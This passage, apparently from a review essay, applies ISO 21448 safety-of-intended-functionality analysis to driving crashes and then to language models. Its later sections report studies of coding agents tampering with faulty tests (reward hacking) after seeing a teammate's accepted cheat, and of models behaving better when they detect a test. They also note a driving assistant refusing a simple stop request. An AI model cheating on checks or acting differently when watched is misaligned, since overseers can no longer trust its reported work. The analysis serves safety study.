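| Waymo, pole | Pole at street level | Performance | Detected, rated harmless | Yes | Missing map edge |
| Waymo, school bus | Bus waiting with its stop arm out | Both | Detected, intention misjudged | Yes | Priority rules, later a remote assistant |
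| Ford | Stationary vehicle at high speed | Specification | Not public | Yes, a known design limit | Drivers, speed, monitoring |
| Tesla | Road user in glare, fog or dust | Performance, perhaps both | Missed or lost | Yes | Late or missing warnings |

In seven of the eight cases, a competent team could have written down the condition in a workshop, although the articulated bus required combining two entries. The developers had not found out how their own system would respond. This is a reason not to treat a long list of conditions as the main product of the analysis. The worksheet column that records whether the response is acceptable would have mattered more, if someone had filled it in from test results.

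Perception in the narrow sense of finding objects was clearly the central problem only in Williston and the Tesla cases. The Uber, Cruise and Waymo cars had all detected the object at some point, and the harm followed from how the system classified it, what the system predicted, how it scored the damage, or its rule for what to do next. A better detector would probably not have helped with the school buses. The design limit NHTSA described would have kept the Ford cars from braking whether or not they had detected the stationary vehicles. In the four cases with a human in the car, the human was supposed to catch the error and did not.

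These proportions cannot be generalised to automated driving as a whole, because the eight cases are ones that a regulator pursued or the press noticed. This selection favours fatal crashes, cases involving children and well-known companies, and it leaves out near misses. Outsiders often cannot check the details, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from heavily redacted federal records.

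The sample is also biased towards foreseeable conditions. Investigators have to explain a crash in words, and a condition that people can describe afterwards nearly always seems foreseeable in hindsight. If a network misses a car because of a pixel pattern that nobody can describe, the crash is likely to be recorded as driver inattention or not recorded at all.

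## Extending the analysis to language models and open-ended AI

The documented crashes all involved systems whose only task was driving. Language models generate text for many tasks and accept anything a person can type. Some already convert spoken requests into vehicle commands or write software with little supervision. A few researchers have tried to apply the concepts of ISO 21448 to language models.

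### Driving models that produce text

The closest case is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and produces both a planned path and text. It still drives a car, so its ODD, hazardous behaviours and camera physics are familiar. But it does not output a list of objects, which the method of Czarnecki and Kuwajima requires.

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA study Alpamayo R1, a model of this kind with 10 billion parameters. It plans a path of 64 points and gives a written explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. The researchers ran it on 1,996 real driving clips and repeated each clip with four levels of random pixel noise, two levels of fog, a darker image and a brighter one. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the correct one. The noise limit is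 the highest tested noise level σ at which this error stays less than 15% above its value on clean images.

For all clips together, the limit was σ = 50. The separate limits ranged from 30 to 70, the strongest noise tested.

| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit (95% interval) | Share of large path changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% |
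| Passing | 177 | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |
| Edging to the right | 7 | 30 (30–70) | 13.6% |

The last column covers only the tests in which the degraded images changed the model's explanation, about a third of the total. In those tests, the path moved about five times as far from the clean-image path as it did in the other tests. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted the changes into six bands by size, and the column gives the share in the top two. They conclude that an ODD needs both numbers for each scenario, because at stop signals the model tolerates more noise than in lane keeping but makes large changes four times as often.

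The idea is sensible, but the separate limits are weaker evidence than they look. On the clips with a scenario label, the overall error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres and the permitted error was 2.209 metres, so an allowance of 16% instead of 15% would have raised the overall limit to 70 too. A percentage allowance also permits a larger increase in error in scenarios where the model is already less accurate, about 37 centimetres at stop signals and 20 in lane keeping. The severity column is not based on collision data, so it may count a car that merely waits too long at a stop sign.

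The explanations are of limited use for judging danger. A changed explanation is a warning sign, but how much the wording changed was almost uncorrelated with how far the path moved (r = −0.03).

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, look beyond perception. They tested Talk2Drive, open-source software in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a vehicle command. They treat slow responses under ISO 21448 and behaviour that conflicts with human intent under ISO/PAS 8800. They gave each of four models 30 requests. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to command. A car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo also refused the request "Stop here please".

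Newer models may be faster and refuse less often, but Feakins and colleagues also had no agreed correct answers. They compared the models with a keyword rule, which responds to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane. The models agreed with the rule on 57% to 70% of requests, and the researchers point out that a disagreement could be an error or an improvement. Their safety argument for such a car still lacks adequate evidence for several of its goals.

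### Concept by concept

Coding agents are language models that read files, write code and run tests with little human direction. A team of them is a good test case for the terminology because the agents act on the world but do not drive vehicles.

| Concept | Car in the low sun | Team of coding agents | Is there a workable counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Roads, weather, speeds | Permitted tasks, tools, data and users | Yes, for one deployment |
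| Specification | Detect stopped vehicles in time to brake | Written rules, such as not tampering with tests | Partly |
| Triggering condition | Stopped vehicle against a low sun | A teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record | Yes, for a given model version |
| Ground truth | Labelled vehicles | Results of hidden tests | Only for tasks with checkable results |
| Hazardous behaviour | Not braking | Delivering wrong code as finished work | Yes, if the system's actions are visible |
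| Exposure | Share of driving into a low sun | Share of tasks in which the condition occurs | Only with records of real use |

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD to general-purpose models. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of such a model without an ODD because it has too many applications. The proposal calls for a separate assessment of each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. The proposed ODD covers the application, the people involved, the system's data and interfaces, protected characteristics such as age, and the organisation's assets. Analysts consider every category for each hazard they enter in a worksheet. The proposal leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard.

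*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the ODD of a language-model agent as a certified set of states of the world, adding authorisation rules and social norms to the usual physical conditions. In its example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, one of which is closed for a clinical procedure. Software compares the robot's plan with the current state of the building and blocks the visit to the closed room. The definition is workable for a robot in a known building, but the paper argues for a design and does not test one.

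Specifications carry over less well to language models. A rule against tampering with tests is testable, but "be helpful", like "detect pedestrians", is too vague to test. Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment (making a system follow human values and intentions). On this view, alignment is a system requirement, and a system that meets its requirements can still do harm. ISO 21448 calls this an insufficiency of specification.

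ISO defines hazardous behaviour for the whole vehicle. Text does no harm until a person or program acts on it, so an analysis of a language model has to include that person or program. This is fairly easy for an agent that submits code. It is harder for a chat assistant, because the same medical answer may help one reader and harm another.

### A triggering condition for coding agents

Language models can fail under describable conditions even when nothing is broken. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

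When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted". Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats, which provides better evidence of cause.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

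The 44% is far above the 7% for lone agents, probably because team agents were told that a program counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told this, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when not told. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A triggering condition for one model may not be one for another, as with glare and camera networks.

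Changing the label also reduced cheating, from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations: agents treat the label as permission, and the record shows them a method that works. If permission is the cause, a team should accept code only after it passes hidden tests. If the method is the cause, the team should also remove rejected cheats from the record, though Vaid has not yet tested removing them.

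A triggering condition can still affect an agent's behaviour after the condition is gone. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. By contrast, a camera perception network with fixed weights detects vehicles normally once the sun is behind the car.

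Under ISO 21448, the agents had a performance insufficiency because they broke a written rule. The acceptance check had an insufficiency of specification because it counted passing a faulty test as success. Vaid measured cheating on benchmark problems rather than harm, so an accepted cheat is still only a potential triggering condition. Every benchmark problem also contained a faulty test. Nobody has published the rates for real tasks, but if one task in 500 has such a test and a tenth of those tasks come with an accepted cheat in view, the condition arises in one task in 5,000.

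### Weak slices and rare behaviour

Slice discovery has a direct counterpart for text. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each benchmark question requires. It converts the descriptions into embeddings, groups similar ones and divides each group into smaller ones to form a tree, and a language model then names each branch. Starting from the top, it tests whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a weak branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also weak, so it does not list "algebra" when the problem is only abstract algebra.

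On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini, an older model, scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that required trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of branches tested, so a team should confirm each weakness on new questions. The method could show that a model is weak at a skill such as trigonometry, but an analyst would still have to find the circumstances in which the errors do harm.

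Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address estimation. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. An evaluation with one harmless answer per query would miss most queries with a *p* of 1%. Jones and colleagues measure *p* for every query and extrapolate from the highest values. They convert each into a score:

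score = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest queries, the score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so −log p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. If the riskiest 1% of queries have a *p* of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000, then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a *p* of about 2%.

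The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries and made forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, but some were so far off that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. In most of these tests, *p* was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes other ways of giving the same instructions.

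Unlike a failure-free bound, which uses only the absence of failures, this method also uses how close each query came to failing. Like extreme value analysis of near-crashes, it has the weakness of assuming that the evaluation contains the same kinds of input as real use. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), omitting a rare kind of input from the evaluation biases such forecasts downwards. An evaluation of coding agents working alone would have this gap, because the agents would never encounter a teammate's cheat.

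*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead states the distribution of prompts explicitly. Its method, RareTrap, generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and searches near them for prompts with worse responses. If it keeps 10% at each of two stages and 30% of the next set crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Unlike adaptive stress testing, RareTrap gives an overall probability. The team used it to study excessively long and repetitive responses, with as few as 200 model responses per estimate.

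That probability holds only for the artificial prompts, which the software assembles from word fragments. Changing the model that supplies the fragments changes the result, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate in real use. An engineer can calculate how often a westbound road faces a low sun, but has no comparable way to calculate how often people will type a particular prompt. Developers with usage records can better estimate how often failures will occur in real use. Eshra and colleagues describe how OpenAI estimates rates of unwanted behaviour in conversations that resemble real use, although the estimates become imprecise for very rare events.

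### Where the comparison breaks down

A catalogue of camera problems can be fairly short because many causes act through a few physical mechanisms, such as loss of contrast. No comparable theory predicts which changes to a text will affect a language model's behaviour. When Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Testers can still change one condition at a time, but they must repeat the tests for each model and cannot assume that similar wording has a similar effect.

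Users also adapt, unlike physical triggering conditions such as sunlight. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts do not cover attackers who adjust their queries to the model, or people who use it in new ways. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so analysts could likewise leave attackers to security specialists. But for language models, that would exclude some of the most serious risks, including the requests about dangerous substances that Jones and colleagues studied.

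A camera network gives the same output for an image whether it comes from a test set or the road, but a language model may pick up signs of a test, such as an artificial setting, and behave better than it would in use. Evidence from real use reduces this problem, much as field monitoring does under Clause 13, but someone has to recognise the failures. Developers often use another language model to judge the outputs, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that such judges make mistakes.

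Frequent updates are a smaller obstacle for language models than for cars. A new version makes old results doubtful, but a team can rerun thousands of text conversations without test drivers or a simulated road. The team does need to know when the model has changed, which can be difficult if it uses another company's model.

### Restricting the analysis to one deployment

The most basic objection to extending the analysis is that language models lack a bounded domain, and the best reply is to analyse a deployment instead of a model. A company that uses a coding agent on one set of files with fixed tools can list conditions such as faulty tests, contradictory instructions and accepted cheats, test the agent under each condition, and count how often each one occurs in its records. *DriveSafe* (2026) narrows the scope in a similar way with a list of risks for language-model driving assistants.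 One of its example questions is whether a driver may overtake on the right when the left lane is blocked. The answer depends on the country and the road, so an analyst needs to know the deployment to define a correct response.

A deployment's boundary is useful only if the system can enforce it. People can ask a shopping assistant about medication, and a filter meant to reject such questions will sometimes fail. The filter therefore needs its own list of triggering conditions, as does software that detects a blinded camera. An assistant meant to answer anything has no boundary to enforce, so analysts can cover only selected uses.

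Companies that build on someone else's model also lack information. Feakins and colleagues point out that a carmaker can require a supplier to document how it trained a purpose-built network, but has little control over the training of a general model. Outside researchers face the same problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to a coding agent used inside a leading AI company, and identifies hazardous scenarios that current frameworks do not address. It does not include a full risk assessment because that would require operational data the companies do not publish, but it lists what they would have to disclose.
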